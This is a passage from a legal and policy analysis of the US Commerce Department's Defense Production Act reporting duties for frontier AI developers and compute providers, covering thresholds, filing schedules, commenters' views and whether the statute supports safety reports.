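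BIS's past practice therefore supports the January 2024 survey better than it supports the 2024 proposed rule. The survey was a single compulsory questionnaire sent to companies BIS had selected. BIS had worked this way for decades, though some of the subject matter was new. The proposed rule would have covered that subject matter too, but it would also have required companies to identify themselves, put them under an ongoing duty to report, and made them give advance notice of their plans.

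## What did Commerce ask AI developers to report?

The January 2024 survey and the 2024 proposed rule both carried out the same passage of the 2023 order. In section 4.2(a), President Biden listed the information the Commerce Department had to collect. In section 4.2(b), he set temporary thresholds for who had to supply it and told Commerce to replace them after consulting the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence.

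### The contents of section 4.2

A company that was developing a dual-use foundation model, or showing an intent to develop one, had to describe its current and planned training and the physical and cybersecurity measures that protected it against "sophisticated threats". Tampering was a concern as well as theft, because someone who alters training data can change how the finished model behaves.

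The company also had to report who owned the model weights, who possessed them, and how it protected them. The owner and the possessor can be different companies, for example when a developer stores its weights on a cloud provider's machines.

Companies also had to report how their models performed in red-team tests and what they had done to meet their safety objectives. Until NIST issued guidance on testing, Biden's order named four subjects for these reports: whether a model makes it easier for non-state actors to develop, acquire or use biological weapons, whether it can find and exploit software flaws, whether it can use software or tools to influence real or virtual events, and whether it can copy or spread itself. This interim list omits chemical and nuclear weapons, although the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model includes them.

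The duty to report computing clusters covered more than AI developers. Any company, individual or other organization that acquired, developed or possessed a large enough cluster had to report its existence, location and total computing power. A cloud provider with such a cluster had to report it even if the provider had never trained a model. Developers often rent their chips from someone else, so these reports gave officials a way to notice large-scale training that a developer had not reported.

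### The thresholds

Biden's order covered models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations in total, which is a 1 followed by 26 zeros. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. The order gives no reason for the difference, but biological models tend to be much smaller than general-purpose ones, so the higher threshold would probably have excluded nearly all of them.

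A cluster counted if it could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second for AI training. This is a rate, whereas the threshold for models is a total number of operations. The two are easy to confuse, and *OpenAI and Other Tech Giants Will Have to Warn the US Government* (2024), a news story from the day of the survey, wrongly gives the threshold for models in operations per second.

The threshold for models was high, so the reporting duty mostly concerned models that companies had not yet built. The same story cites a Congressional Research Service report suggesting that 10^26 operations was slightly more than OpenAI had used to train GPT-4, its best model at the time. As late as September 2024, BIS wrote in the Federal Register that the threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use".

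In the 2024 proposed rule, BIS kept the two main numbers but changed several of the conditions around them.

| | 2023 order | 2024 proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| General models | Any model trained with more than 10^26 operations | Any training run using more than 10^26 operations |
| Biological models | More than 10^23 operations | Left to a separate survey |
| Cluster speed | 10^20 operations per second | More than 10^20 operations per second, "without sparsity" |
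| Cluster networking | Over 100 gigabits per second | Over 300 gigabits per second |
| Cluster location | A single data center | No such condition |

Sparsity is a technique that lets some chips skip part of the arithmetic when many of the numbers are zero. Manufacturers often advertise the resulting higher speed, but BIS did not allow companies to use that figure. It also counted multiplying two numbers and adding a third as two operations. Without such rules, two companies with identical machines could reach different conclusions about whether they had to report.

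The higher networking speed would exclude clusters with slower connections. Dropping the condition about a single data center would include more clusters, since a company could no longer avoid reporting simply by dividing its machines between two neighboring buildings. But BIS still required "data center networking" and did not explain whether a link between two sites would qualify.

Applying the threshold to a training run instead of a model also left a gap. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations to train a model and another 3 × 10^25 to refine it. The total of 1.1 × 10^26 exceeds the order's threshold. Under the proposed rule, whether the work exceeded the threshold would depend on whether the two stages counted as one run. BIS defined a training run as any process by which a model learns from data using computing power, including later fine-tuning, but gave no method for adding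 stages together. CCIA (2024), a trade association for computer and internet companies, found the definition unclear and asked BIS to list the activities that companies would not have to report.

### The January 2024 survey

BIS issued its survey on 26 January 2024, two days before Biden's 90-day deadline. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo mentioned it that day at Stanford University. She said companies would have to "share with us every time they train a new large language model", along with their safety data. She did not say what the government might do with the information.

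The following Monday, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden’s Landmark Executive Order* (2024) announced that agencies had used the Defense Production Act to "compel" reports from developers of the most powerful systems. Ben Buchanan, the White House special adviser on AI, said the government wanted "to know AI systems are safe before they’re released to the public". *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, 2024) reported that companies did not yet have to follow a common standard for safety tests. Buchanan's aim went further than the order's requirements, since Commerce could not use section 705 to delay a release.

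The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) chose the survey's recipients from companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop potential dual-use foundation models. Its *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (September 2024) called this a "pilot survey". BIS never announced which companies received it, how many there were or how many replied, and it released no summary of the answers. Journalists named OpenAI, Google and Amazon as companies that the requirement would affect, so it is reasonable to guess that those three received the survey.

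BIS did not include the questions in its proposal either. The best public evidence of what it asked comes from SIIA (2024), a trade association of nearly 400 software and information companies, which wanted some of the questions changed. SIIA called the survey's benchmarks (standard tests of a model's general performance) imperfect measures that developers might game. It asked BIS to refine its questions on tests for dangerous capabilities so that they named the right behaviors. It also thought BIS should focus less on whether a company would "pause" development or deployment, and should recognize that outside evaluators do not usually decide whether a model is fit for release.

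The survey therefore probably covered benchmark scores, dangerous capabilities, pauses and outside evaluation. But SIIA did not quote the form, and some of its remarks may have been about questions it expected in the future.

The government has said little more about compliance. On the order's first anniversary, the White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024) stated that the companies "have notified" Commerce of their red-team results, their plans to train powerful models and their large computing clusters. The Department of Commerce's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024) used the same sentence, so it is not independent confirmation. Officials did not mention the protection of model weights, which the order also covered, or say whether every company had answered in full. The main developers probably cooperated, since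 nobody reported a refusal and BIS never publicly threatened a subpoena, but no public source outside the administration confirms it.

### How the 2024 proposed rule would have worked

Biden had required information "on an ongoing basis", so a single questionnaire was not enough. On 11 September 2024, BIS proposed adding section 702.7 to its survey rules, with public comments due by 11 October. The rule never took effect, but the proposal set out the procedure in some detail.

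The duty would have applied to "covered U.S. persons", meaning American citizens and permanent residents, any individual in the United States, and organizations formed under American law, including their foreign branches. The organizations would have included universities and research centers as well as businesses. A foreign company training a model abroad would not have been covered unless it worked through an American entity.

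A company would have to report if it engaged in an "applicable activity", which meant conducting a training run above the threshold or acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a large enough cluster. It would also have to report if it planned to do either within six months, which gave a definite meaning to the order's vague phrase "an intent to develop". The training requirement depended only on whether a run exceeded the threshold and applied to any AI model, so a company could not avoid reporting by arguing that its model was too harmless to meet the definition of a dual-use foundation model.

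Notices would be due by email on 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October. Each would cover the quarter just ended and the following six months. Companies that had answered the January survey would have to report only what had changed.

After receiving a notice, BIS would send the company questions, and the company would have 30 calendar days to answer them all. If BIS found a filing incomplete, the company would have 14 days to correct it, and another 14 each time BIS found the new version incomplete. If BIS asked the company to clarify an answer, the company would have seven days to respond but could ask for more time.

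The questions had to address planned training, model weights, red-team results and "other information" about safety, reliability or national security. BIS listed the last category among the things that section 4.2(a) "mandates", but that section does not mention it. Companies would have had good reason to object, because a category this broad would let BIS ask about almost anything a developer did.

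The proposed rule, by contrast, was less demanding than the order on red-team tests. The order's reference to NIST's guidance had come close to making tests compulsory. BIS dropped that reference and asked only for performance in "relevant AI red-team testing". Under that wording, a company could report whatever relevant tests it had done.

A company that stopped these activities would still have to email BIS every quarter to confirm that it had none. After seven such affirmations in a row, it could stop emailing until it had something to report. BIS did not explain why it chose seven. The affirmations were probably meant to distinguish a company with nothing to report from one that had stopped filing.

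### One developer's calendar

Suppose the rule had been in force in 2025 and a developer was building a cluster of Nvidia H100s, which many companies then used to train large models. An H100 can perform about 989 trillion (9.89 × 10^14) operations per second on 16-bit numbers without sparsity. It would take about 101,000 chips to reach the threshold of 10^20 operations per second, so a cluster of 102,000 would exceed it if its network was fast enough.

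No cluster runs at its theoretical maximum, because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. At 40% utilization, a cluster right at the cluster reporting threshold performs 4 × 10^19 operations per second. It would take about 29 days to reach 10^26 operations and about 42 minutes to pass the order's threshold for biological models.

The training threshold is easier to reach than the cluster threshold. A developer with 25,000 H100s would be far below the cluster threshold, but at the same utilization it could perform 10^26 operations in about 117 days. The number of chips needed to reach the cluster threshold also depends on the number format, which BIS did not specify in the proposed rule. An H100 is about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, so about 51,000 chips would be enough if 8-bit operations counted.

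The developer plans to switch on its 102,000 chips on 1 August and to train a model on them throughout September. Its notice of 15 April must include both plans, since both fall before 15 October. If BIS sends questions on 22 April, the answers are due on 22 May. If BIS finds them incomplete on 2 June, the developer has until 16 June to correct them. If BIS asks for a clarification on 23 June, the reply is due by 30 June. The next notice is due on 15 July.

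In July, the developer reports the same two plans and any changes to them. On 15 October, it reports that it has acquired the cluster and completed the run. By then it may have red-team results, but if BIS sends its questions that day, the answers aren't due until 14 November, and the developer could release the model before then. The rule would therefore have given BIS several months' notice of the training, but BIS might not have learned the test results before the model's release.

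If the developer then trained nothing else of this size and acquired no more clusters, it would send its seven affirmations from 15 January 2026 to 15 July 2027. But a company with 102,000 chips would be unlikely to go that long without another large training run, and each new run would restart the count.

The proposal was unclear about whether a company had to keep reporting a cluster that it had already reported and still owned. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) raised this question. The rule's wording suggests the company did not have to, because "acquiring, developing, or coming into possession" describes getting a cluster rather than keeping one. But the order also covered possession, and BIS told companies in its introduction to the rule to keep filing for as long as they met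 the requirements.

CCIA suggested letting companies affirm that a reported model or cluster was still operating. BIS had already promised in the introduction to its rule that a company with no changes could send a simple notification, so it only had to put that promise into the rule's text.

### Quarterly or yearly?

BIS chose quarterly notices to get timely information on a schedule that companies could plan around. The trade associations wanted fewer reports. SIIA and CCIA asked for one or two a year, and the Chamber of Commerce would accept only annual reports. CCIA also wanted 60 days to answer questions instead of 30.

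They based their argument mainly on the workload. BIS estimated that reporting would take a total of 5,000 hours a year for between zero and 15 companies, or about 83 hours for each quarterly filing if all 15 reported. The Chamber asked its members and concluded that this was too low, because a company would need its computing, modeling, testing, forecasting and legal teams to work on each report. The Chamber also misread 333 hours a year as the most that BIS expected a company to spend. That figure is the lowest average consistent with BIS's estimate, since fewer companies would mean more hours each.

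The associations were probably right that BIS's figure was too low, given how many subjects the questions had to cover. But none offered its own figure, and the companies involved could afford to build some of the largest computers in the world.

MIRI (2024), a nonprofit research institute in Berkeley concerned with the risks of advanced AI, supported quarterly notices and the six-month horizon, and warned that reporting less than twice a year would be insufficient. If a company filed only on 15 January and looked six months ahead, a run that it planned in May and carried out in September would go unreported until the following January. Annual reports would work only with a longer horizon, and MIRI noted that developers already find it hard to predict what they will be doing in six months. Reporting twice a year would cover every planned run with half the paperwork of quarterly notices, so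 it was the more reasonable of the industry's requests.

Neither schedule gives BIS prompt notice of a sudden decision. If the developer with 102,000 chips switched them on on 1 August and immediately started an unplanned run, the run would finish around 30 August, but the developer would not have to tell BIS until 15 October. MIRI therefore proposed an extra notice, for example within one business week, when a company departs from its reported plans. It thought this would also remove an incentive to start risky runs just after filing. *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements* (Chaudhry, 2024), a comment from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, similarly recommends that companies report unforeseen dangerous capabilities within a week of discovering them. These short notices would give officials more information than an additional routine report, and most companies would seldom have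 to send one.

### Counting operations instead of measuring danger

When Raimondo announced the survey, the economist Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, pointed out that a model can be dangerous without crossing a computation threshold. Omaar also warned in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule* that the thresholds might miss high-performing models.

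MIRI, which wanted strong reporting requirements, estimated that better training methods halve the computation needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, after two years a developer could match a model trained with 10^26 operations using about 1.25 × 10^25, an eighth of the threshold. Developers can also improve a finished model by fine-tuning it, giving it tools, or letting it do more computation when it answers a question. OpenAI had just demonstrated the last of these with its o1 model. These improvements would add little or nothing to a count of training operations.

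MIRI still concluded that computation was the best measure available. It suits a rule about future plans because a company can estimate in advance how much computation it will use, but can't test the abilities of a model that doesn't exist yet. A high threshold also limits the reporting duty to a few rich companies. Computation was therefore a sensible way to decide who had to file, provided that BIS kept updating the threshold, as the order required. It would have been a poor way to decide which models were safe, but BIS did not propose using it for that.

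SIIA and CCIA accepted a threshold based on computation and asked for a consistent way to count it. They recommended principles that the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, had published after the January survey. Using these principles would have helped with cases such as the model trained in two stages, but BIS would have adopted a method written by the companies it was trying to monitor.

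The Center for Data Innovation (2024), for which Omaar wrote, also feared that centralized reporting would discourage people from taking part in open-source projects, in which outside developers share and improve a model. It asked BIS to adjust the requirements. The concern seems overstated because the threshold was 10^26 operations, far more computing than volunteers could afford. A large company that releases its models openly would have to report, but it could do so without involving the people who later modify them, unless those people also exceeded the threshold.

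### How much to ask, and in what form

Commenters disagreed about the questions. SIIA wanted BIS to collect less information but let companies answer some questions more openly. It pointed out that developers may put some safeguards in the model and others in the product built on it, so questions about the model alone would give a misleading picture. It also thought BIS would learn more by asking whether a company had suitable safeguards than whether it would pause. CCIA wanted BIS to consult openly with industry to develop a predictable questionnaire limited to essential data.

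Chaudhry wanted far more detail. He asked for the raw data from red-team tests, including results companies had discarded as anomalies. Developers usually report averages, but a single rare failure could matter a great deal if it helped someone make a biological weapon. He also wanted anonymized profiles of the testers, listing their expertise and any financial ties to the company. A test in which the model fails to help a novice might mean little if the people judging its answers knew no biology.

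Companies had to notify BIS of new clusters, but MIRI noted that none of BIS's topics expressly covered the clusters' location, capacity, use or security. The order itself had already required companies to report location and capacity. MIRI proposed a fifth topic to cover all four. It also wanted BIS to ask how companies were using AI to speed up their own research, and how quickly they could shut a cluster down. It cited a fire at a French data center where cutting the power took three hours because the building had no universal switch.

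Fixed questions let officials compare answers, for example to see whether one developer protects its model weights worse than another. Open questions are better for a subject where the tests keep changing, but they let a company choose what to emphasize. BIS could have combined the two by requiring a few standard facts, such as the computation used, the tests run and their full range of results, and leaving room for explanation. Its proposal left the choice to instructions that BIS would send each company after the company notified it. Companies would have seen the exact questions only then, with 30 days to answer them.

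## Does the text of the Act cover reports on AI safety?

Section 705 lets officials gather information to administer the DPA or to study how well American industry can support the national defense. Both purposes depend on what "national defense" means because, as Neenan and Nicastro explain, officials may use the Act's main powers only to promote or support the national defense. A company unsure whether it had to report on AI safety would therefore start with that definition.

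### How Congress widened "national defense"

Under 50 U.S.C. 4552(14), national defense means "programs for military and energy production or construction", along with space programs, stockpiles, homeland security, military or infrastructure aid to foreign countries, and activities directly connected with any of these. The definition also includes protecting and restoring critical infrastructure, and emergency preparedness under Title VI of the Stafford Act, the main federal disaster law.

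Congress built up this list over almost 60 years. The changes below come from Levin and the amendment notes in the U.S. Code.

| Year | What the definition covered or gained |
|---|---|
| 1950 | Activities of the armed forces, the Atomic Energy Commission and other agencies concerned with defense, and aid under a 1949 military assistance act |
| 1953 | Construction, stockpiling, and military assistance to foreign nations in general |
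| 1970 | Space |
| 1992 | A rewritten definition that included energy production |
| 1994 | Emergency preparedness under the Stafford Act |
| 2003 | Protection and restoration of critical infrastructure |
| 2009 | Homeland security, and infrastructure assistance to foreign nations |

Congress had already named energy a strategic and critical material under Title I in 1980, which is probably why some accounts date its inclusion to that year.

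The 1950 definition of national defense was almost circular, since it covered any agency "substantially concerned with the national defense", but it clearly centered on the military. The current definition covers terrorism and damage to power grids even if the military is not involved. Under it, homeland security includes efforts to prevent terrorist attacks in the United States, make the country less vulnerable to them, limit the damage and recover. Critical infrastructure means systems, "whether physical or cyber-based", whose loss would have a debilitating effect on national security, including the economy and public health.

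Among the DPA's nonmilitary terms, homeland security and infrastructure protection best support AI safety reports. Whether a model can help a terrorist make a biological weapon is relevant to homeland security, and whether it can break into computer systems is relevant to protecting infrastructure. Emergency preparedness offers less support. The Stafford Act defines it broadly, as measures to prepare for a hazard or limit its effects on civilians, but the DPA includes only activities "conducted pursuant to" Title VI of that law, and Commerce collected its AI reports under the DPA itself.

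The timing of the 2003 amendment also helps the government's case. Congress added critical infrastructure to the definition of "national defense" in the same law that added industry studies to section 705. So when it approved studies of how industry can "support the national defense", it had more in mind than weapons and military supplies.

### BIS's argument in four steps

When BIS proposed its reporting rule in the Federal Register, it had to explain how safety tests relate to defense production. It quoted only the first sentence of the Act's definition of "national defense", a sentence that does not mention protecting critical infrastructure, and based most of its case on the needs of companies that supply the military.

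BIS first addressed the defense industry's access to AI models. Manufacturers already used AI models to make aircraft, tanks and missile launchers more accurate and easier to maneuver, to filter noise from satellite and radar signals, and to detect cyberattacks faster. BIS expected dual-use foundation models to improve these products further. Other countries were trying to build such models into their defense equipment, so American suppliers would have to do the same to stay competitive. BIS pointed out that the Act itself links American industry's international competitiveness to its ability to support the national defense. Officials therefore needed to know how many companies were developing these models, planned to develop them, or had the hardware to do so, and what the models were like. They could then decide whether to stimulate development or support particular kinds of model.

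The models also had to be reliable, because a military product that behaves unpredictably can injure or kill people, and the government can't use it where the margin for error is small. BIS wanted to know how companies tested their models and trained them to respond to different inputs, so that it could judge which models defense suppliers could use.

BIS's third concern was that an attacker might disable a model or manipulate its behavior. It therefore wanted information about each developer's cybersecurity measures, resources and practices, to help the government decide which models were secure enough to build into products essential to national defense.

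Finally, BIS argued that the defense industry had to prepare for foreign adversaries and non-state actors who might use the models, for example to develop weapons. Officials therefore needed to know about any dangerous capabilities that developers had found. The red-team results would help them decide whether to invest in the defense industrial base to counter those capabilities. From these arguments, BIS concluded that it needed to conduct "an ongoing assessment of the AI industry".

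The argument about access is close to the case for an ordinary industrial base survey. Its main weakness in 2024 was that BIS's examples concerned AI models in general, while its claims about dual-use foundation models were predictions. In the arguments about reliability and security, the government and its contractors are buyers who need to know whether a product works. Buyers can usually get this information from the seller, but a survey also covers companies that haven't yet offered to sell them anything.

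The argument about adversaries treats AI models as a danger, not as something the military might buy. BIS connected this argument to the Act through possible investments in industry, which Title III can fund. But BIS also wanted the information to help ensure "adequate safeguards" against theft and misuse. Section 705 gives officials no power to order safeguards, so this goal sounds more like the work of a safety regulator. BIS would have had a stronger textual case if it had relied on the investments alone.

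### How closely must a report relate to defense?

Lawyers who examined the order disagreed about how close the connection to national defense must be. *The AI Executive Order*, which the law firm Morrison Foerster published in November 2023, focuses on the definition of national defense. It quotes the current wording and the Stafford Act's language about hazards but leaves open whether the required disclosures fall within them. The definition is the right place to start, but it can't settle the matter alone, because a report may concern homeland security without helping anyone use the Act's powers or study an industry.

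Bullock and colleagues at the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organization, start from section 705 instead. They argue that it requires no national emergency. At most, the information must be relevant to national defense as the Act defines it, and they think the AI reports probably meet that standard. They note that in February 2022 a White House science council listed "Safe and/or secure AI" among technologies potentially significant to national security. They call the main public objections to the order "legally dubious".

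But they considered the order's use of section 705 aggressive for peacetime and its indefinite duty to report unusual. They cited President George H. W. Bush, who objected in 1992 that using the section in peacetime to collect industrial data would "intrude inappropriately" into the lives of business owners and workers. Bush's remark has no legal force, and it has mattered less since Congress expressly approved industry studies in 2003.

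The Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research center at George Mason University, offers the narrowest of the three readings. Mehra (2025), in *Executive Orders on AI*, accepts that section 705 gives the president considerable discretion over reports, but stresses that he can use it only to enforce or administer the Act, which she thinks exists to make critical goods and services available for national defense. She argues that, to be lawful, an order on AI must have a concrete "nexus", or connection, to national defense capabilities, address specific threats, and tie its measures to tangible defense needs.

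Her demand for a connection is well founded, because section 705 specifies what the information must be for. Her other conditions are harder to find in the text. The Act covers more than tangible goods, since its definition of "industrial resources" includes services, processes and technologies, and "materials" can include technical information. It also isn't limited to crises, since it defines the domestic industrial base by what companies can supply "during peacetime, national emergency, or war".

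Mehra also argues that the order was aimed at general harms to society, such as bias, fraud and the displacement of workers. Biden mentioned these harms in the order's opening statements of purpose and principle, but in section 4.2, which contains the reporting duty, he referred to safe and reliable AI for national defense and critical infrastructure. BIS's later explanation about military products also supplies some of the connection she found missing.

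Mehra and Bullock's group disagree less about security than their conclusions suggest. Mehra thinks courts would probably defer to an order requiring AI companies to disclose security vulnerabilities to guard against foreign adversaries, and the 2023 order's questions about protecting model weights were close to such a requirement. They disagree more about safety tests, which Mehra sees as preparation for future regulation and Bullock's group sees as part of making the product.

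Mehra suggests that a lawful order could go further than Biden did by requiring developers to evaluate and train their models to counter cyberattacks. Section 705 lets officials collect information, but it doesn't expressly let them decide how a company trains its models, so such an order would need support from another part of the Act.

### Commercial products, safety supervision and "dual-use"

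The order mostly affected companies that built models for ordinary customers. In *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing Should Prompt Congressional Reevaluation*, the National Taxpayers Union called this a clear overreach and argued that nobody had yet shown AI to be vital to national defense. Mehra wrote that AI was not scarce and that the AI market had produced more than $214 billion in revenue in the year after the order.

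The government replies that section 705 applies to "any person", whether or not that person sells to the military. An industry study that covered only existing military suppliers would also be of little use, since officials want to know who else could help. And a product that is plentiful for office workers may still not be reliable or secure enough for a weapons system.

A company might point out that the Act defines "domestic industrial base" by reference to businesses that do certain work under government contracts. That definition also includes businesses that officials would reasonably expect to provide something for national defense. Section 705 uses a different phrase, "United States industrial base", which the Act doesn't define. Congress may not have chosen the different wording deliberately, but a company would need a good reason to read the narrower definition into section 705.

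Later events also weakened the objection. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the DPA against Anthropic, an AI developer, in February 2026. The Defense Department already had a contract for Anthropic's commercial model, Claude, and wanted to use it without the company's restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The dispute shows how quickly the military can come to want a commercial model, though it doesn't prove that such models were vital to defense in 2023. If officials don't study the industry until the military wants a model, they will have little time to prepare.

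A more serious objection is that BIS was using its power to study industrial capacity as a way to supervise product safety. Opponents argued that a law about production could not support restrictions on AI. Reporting doesn't restrict production, but it takes time and money. Bullock and colleagues reply that safety testing is as much a part of sophisticated manufacturing as molding plastic or machining metal. They also cite a 2018 BIS study of the supply chain for the C-17 military aircraft, which has more than ten pages on manufacturers' physical security and cybersecurity spending.

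The C-17 study is a good precedent for asking AI developers how they protect their model weights, but a poor one for asking whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. A toolmaker tests whether its drill works, but it doesn't normally test how much the drill would help a burglar. AI developers do test for misuse, and some decide how to release a model partly on the results. Such tests are therefore often part of producing the model, so the reply from Bullock and colleagues is stronger for AI than it would be for most products.

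The text supports arguments both for and against supervision that continues indefinitely. Section 705 lets the government act by regulation and require companies to keep records, and both powers suit a continuing duty. But the sentence added in 2003 refers to "industry studies", and a study normally ends with findings. BIS could argue that AI changes too fast for a single study to remain useful. It could also rely on its power to collect information for administering the Act, a power with no natural end date. This second argument would be stronger if BIS had named a particular DPA decision that needed new information every quarter, but it referred only to investments and other actions that the government might take.

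Ball and Frazier (2026), in *Kicking the Tires*, read the power more narrowly. They describe Title VII as a "potpourri" of provisions meant to help administer the Act, and think its information power is for finding weak points in supply chains that could affect the country's readiness for war and similar emergencies. They conclude that the DPA is an unlikely basis for forcing companies to submit AI models for government review. This is sensible for that proposal, but it applies less directly to the 2023 order, because requiring a company to give the government a model to examine is a much larger demand than requiring it to report the results of tests it has already run.

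The term "dual-use" creates another problem, because most advanced technologies have both civilian and military uses. If a possible harmful use were enough to justify reporting, BIS could demand regular safety reports from makers of drones, encryption software or machines that produce DNA. The reporting threshold kept the 2023 order far narrower than this, but the Act contains no such limit; Biden set it in the order and told Commerce to update it.

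An earlier version of the Act used the same term. Until 2009 its definition of "critical technology" included any "emerging or dual use technology" that the president designated. Congress removed those words, and the definition now includes any technology that the president designates as "essential to the national defense". Critics can argue that this made the category stricter, and the government can answer that the president still decides what belongs in it. Section 705 requires no such designation, and BIS's proposal didn't cite one, but a designation would have been an easy way for Biden to show that he considered these models essential to defense.

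The best reply to the worry about "dual-use" is that section 705 only lets officials ask questions, and each question must serve one of the section's purposes. A broad reading of "national defense" therefore burdens companies less here than it would under Title I, where the government can direct their business. But the same definition applies throughout the Act, so a reading that seems harmless for a questionnaire can later support a much more forceful demand. Rozenshtein observes that Biden's order made it harder for Anthropic to argue that the DPA doesn't cover AI at all, even though Hegseth was probably threatening to use Title I. Congress could prevent a broad reading from carrying over in this way by amending the definition again, an option Levin raised in his testimony.

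### Testing the reporting items

Whether the reports fit section 705 depends on the item being reported. The table compares the information BIS wanted with each of the section's purposes. The ratings assume that a report must have a real connection to one of those purposes, which is a stricter reading than Bullock and colleagues' but looser than Mehra's.

| Information | Use in administering the Act | Use in an industry study | Fit |
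|---|---|---|---|
| Size and location of computing clusters | Finding who could fill a priority order for computing | Measures capacity | Strong |
| Ownership and possession of model weights | Finding who could supply a model | Identifies suppliers | Strong |
| Current and planned training | Deciding whether industry needs Title III funding | Estimates future supply | Strong |
| Security of training and model weights | Judging whether a supplier is dependable | Finds weak points in supply | Good |
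| Red-team results on software flaws | Deciding whether to fund cyber defenses | Shows what models can do for defense | Good |
| Red-team results on tool use and self-copying | Judging whether a model is safe to buy | Shows how reliable models are | Moderate |
| Red-team results on biological weapons | Deciding whether to fund medical defenses | Mostly indirect | Weak |
| "Other information" on safety or national security | Depends on the question | Depends on the question | Uncertain |

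A computing cluster is to an AI developer roughly what a factory is to a car company, so its size is a natural subject for an industry study. CSET's *A DPA for the 21st Century*, a 2021 paper from a Georgetown University research center, lists computational capacity among the things that AI development depends on, and calls laws that help secure the supply of these things important national security tools. A cluster's location matters too, because the Act's statement of policy encourages companies to spread their industrial facilities across the country so that an enemy can't destroy too many at once. Officials need to know where data centers are to tell whether they are dangerously concentrated.

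Reports on training plans are almost as easy to justify. Title III funding is normally for things that industry would not provide in time on its own, so if three companies already planned to train a suitable model within six months, there would be little reason to pay a fourth to do it. Ownership of model weights matters because the company that trained a model may not be the one that can supply it.

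Questions about security concern theft and tampering. Theft doesn't reduce the supply of a model, since the developer still has its copy, but it can give an adversary the same abilities and remove the military's advantage. Tampering threatens supply more directly because it can make the model unsafe to use.

Some dangerous abilities are also useful. A model that finds flaws in software can help an attacker break into a network or help a defense contractor fix them first, so officials studying the industry's capabilities would want to know how well it performs. They would also want to know how well a model can use software tools without help. A model's ability to copy itself has less military value, but it affects reliability, because a contractor needs to know whether the model will stay on the machines where it is supposed to run.

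The red-team results on biological weapons are the hardest to fit within section 705. Officials can learn little from them about how many models industry can supply or whether a military product will work, so the government needs a longer argument, based mainly on homeland security. A model that helps terrorists obtain biological weapons makes the country more vulnerable. If the tests showed that many more people might soon be able to make such weapons, the country might need more vaccines, drugs and protective equipment. Under Title III, the government can help companies expand production of these supplies, and the test results could help officials decide how to use that power.

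This use of Title III is realistic. Levin notes that in December 2023 Biden authorized the health department to use it to expand American production of essential medicines and medical countermeasures. In October 2024, the department awarded about $17.5 million to a company to make drug ingredients.

Even so, the argument has several steps, and red-team results would be only a small part of the evidence for such a decision. The same reasoning could justify demands for information about almost any threat that industry might help to counter. It would cover hospitals' records of unusual infections just as easily, though few people would call them information about defense production. The Act's wording is broad enough to support the argument, but only on a generous reading of "necessary or appropriate" and of the president's discretion.

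A company also had to describe what it had done to reduce the dangers its tests revealed. If the government is entitled to the test results, it can probably ask about these measures too, because results from before a fix would give a misleading picture of the model. But section 705 would not let BIS reject a fix as inadequate or demand a better one.

Whether the Act covers the "other information" category depends on what BIS asks, and BIS had not yet written the questions. Whether a model works without an internet connection could easily matter to the military, but whether it gives biased advice to job applicants would be much harder to connect with national defense. BIS would have to justify each question separately, even if the rest of the form was lawful.

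## Could the reporting duty have survived a court challenge?

No court ruled on the AI reporting duty. Opponents had raised the possibility of a legal challenge, but Bullock and colleagues wrote in July 2024 that nobody had filed one. There is no public record of a later suit, or of any company refusing to answer the January 2024 survey.

The closest anyone came to challenging the reporting duty in court was a lawsuit over documents. On the day BIS issued the survey, the Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a nonprofit that campaigns for limited government, sued under the Freedom of Information Act. According to Americans for Prosperity's *AFP Foundation Files Lawsuit Over President Biden's AI Overreach* (2024), the foundation had asked Commerce and NIST in November 2023 for records explaining the use of the DPA and had received no response. Winning would have given the foundation those records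 but would not have freed any company from the survey. The foundation probably couldn't have challenged the duty itself, because it was not training large AI models and federal courts hear only plaintiffs whom a rule harms.

### Why companies might have complied

The duty applied to very few companies, and they had several reasons not to sue. Many leading developers had already promised to make some disclosures about safety and security, as Morrison Foerster pointed out in November 2023. Answering one questionnaire also took little effort, while a lawsuit would have required a company to argue publicly that it should not have to tell the government about its safety tests.

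Refusing to report was riskier than suing, because willful refusal is a crime. Rozenshtein, writing about a later dispute over the DPA, reports Bullock's view that a company would most likely comply under protest and immediately ask a court for a temporary order. Complying was fairly safe, because the Act protects a company that obeys a DPA rule even if a court later strikes the rule down (U.S. Code, 2023, "Liability for compliance with invalid regulations").

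Companies would have had more reason to challenge the 2024 proposed rule, since it would have cost them more and had no end date. But companies normally have to wait for a final rule before they can sue, and BIS never issued one. After the November 2024 election, they could also expect the incoming president to revoke the order. The fact that they didn't sue is therefore poor evidence that they thought the duty was lawful.

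### Was AI reporting a "major question"?

Under the major questions doctrine, courts want clear authorization from Congress before reading a vague statute as giving the executive branch a power of great economic or political significance. The leading case is *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022). Congress had told the Environmental Protection Agency to identify the "best system of emission reduction" for power plants, and the Supreme Court refused to read those words as a power to move the country away from coal.

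Mehra argued for applying the doctrine to the 2023 order. She had no figure for the cost of compliance, but expected companies to need specialist staff and thought that delayed products could cost them far more. On the politics, she noted that legislators in 45 states introduced 694 AI-related bills in 2024, which suggested to her that Congress had yet to deal with the subject fully. She conceded that courts had traditionally applied the doctrine to agency regulations, and said only that it was "not inconceivable" that they would extend it to an executive order.

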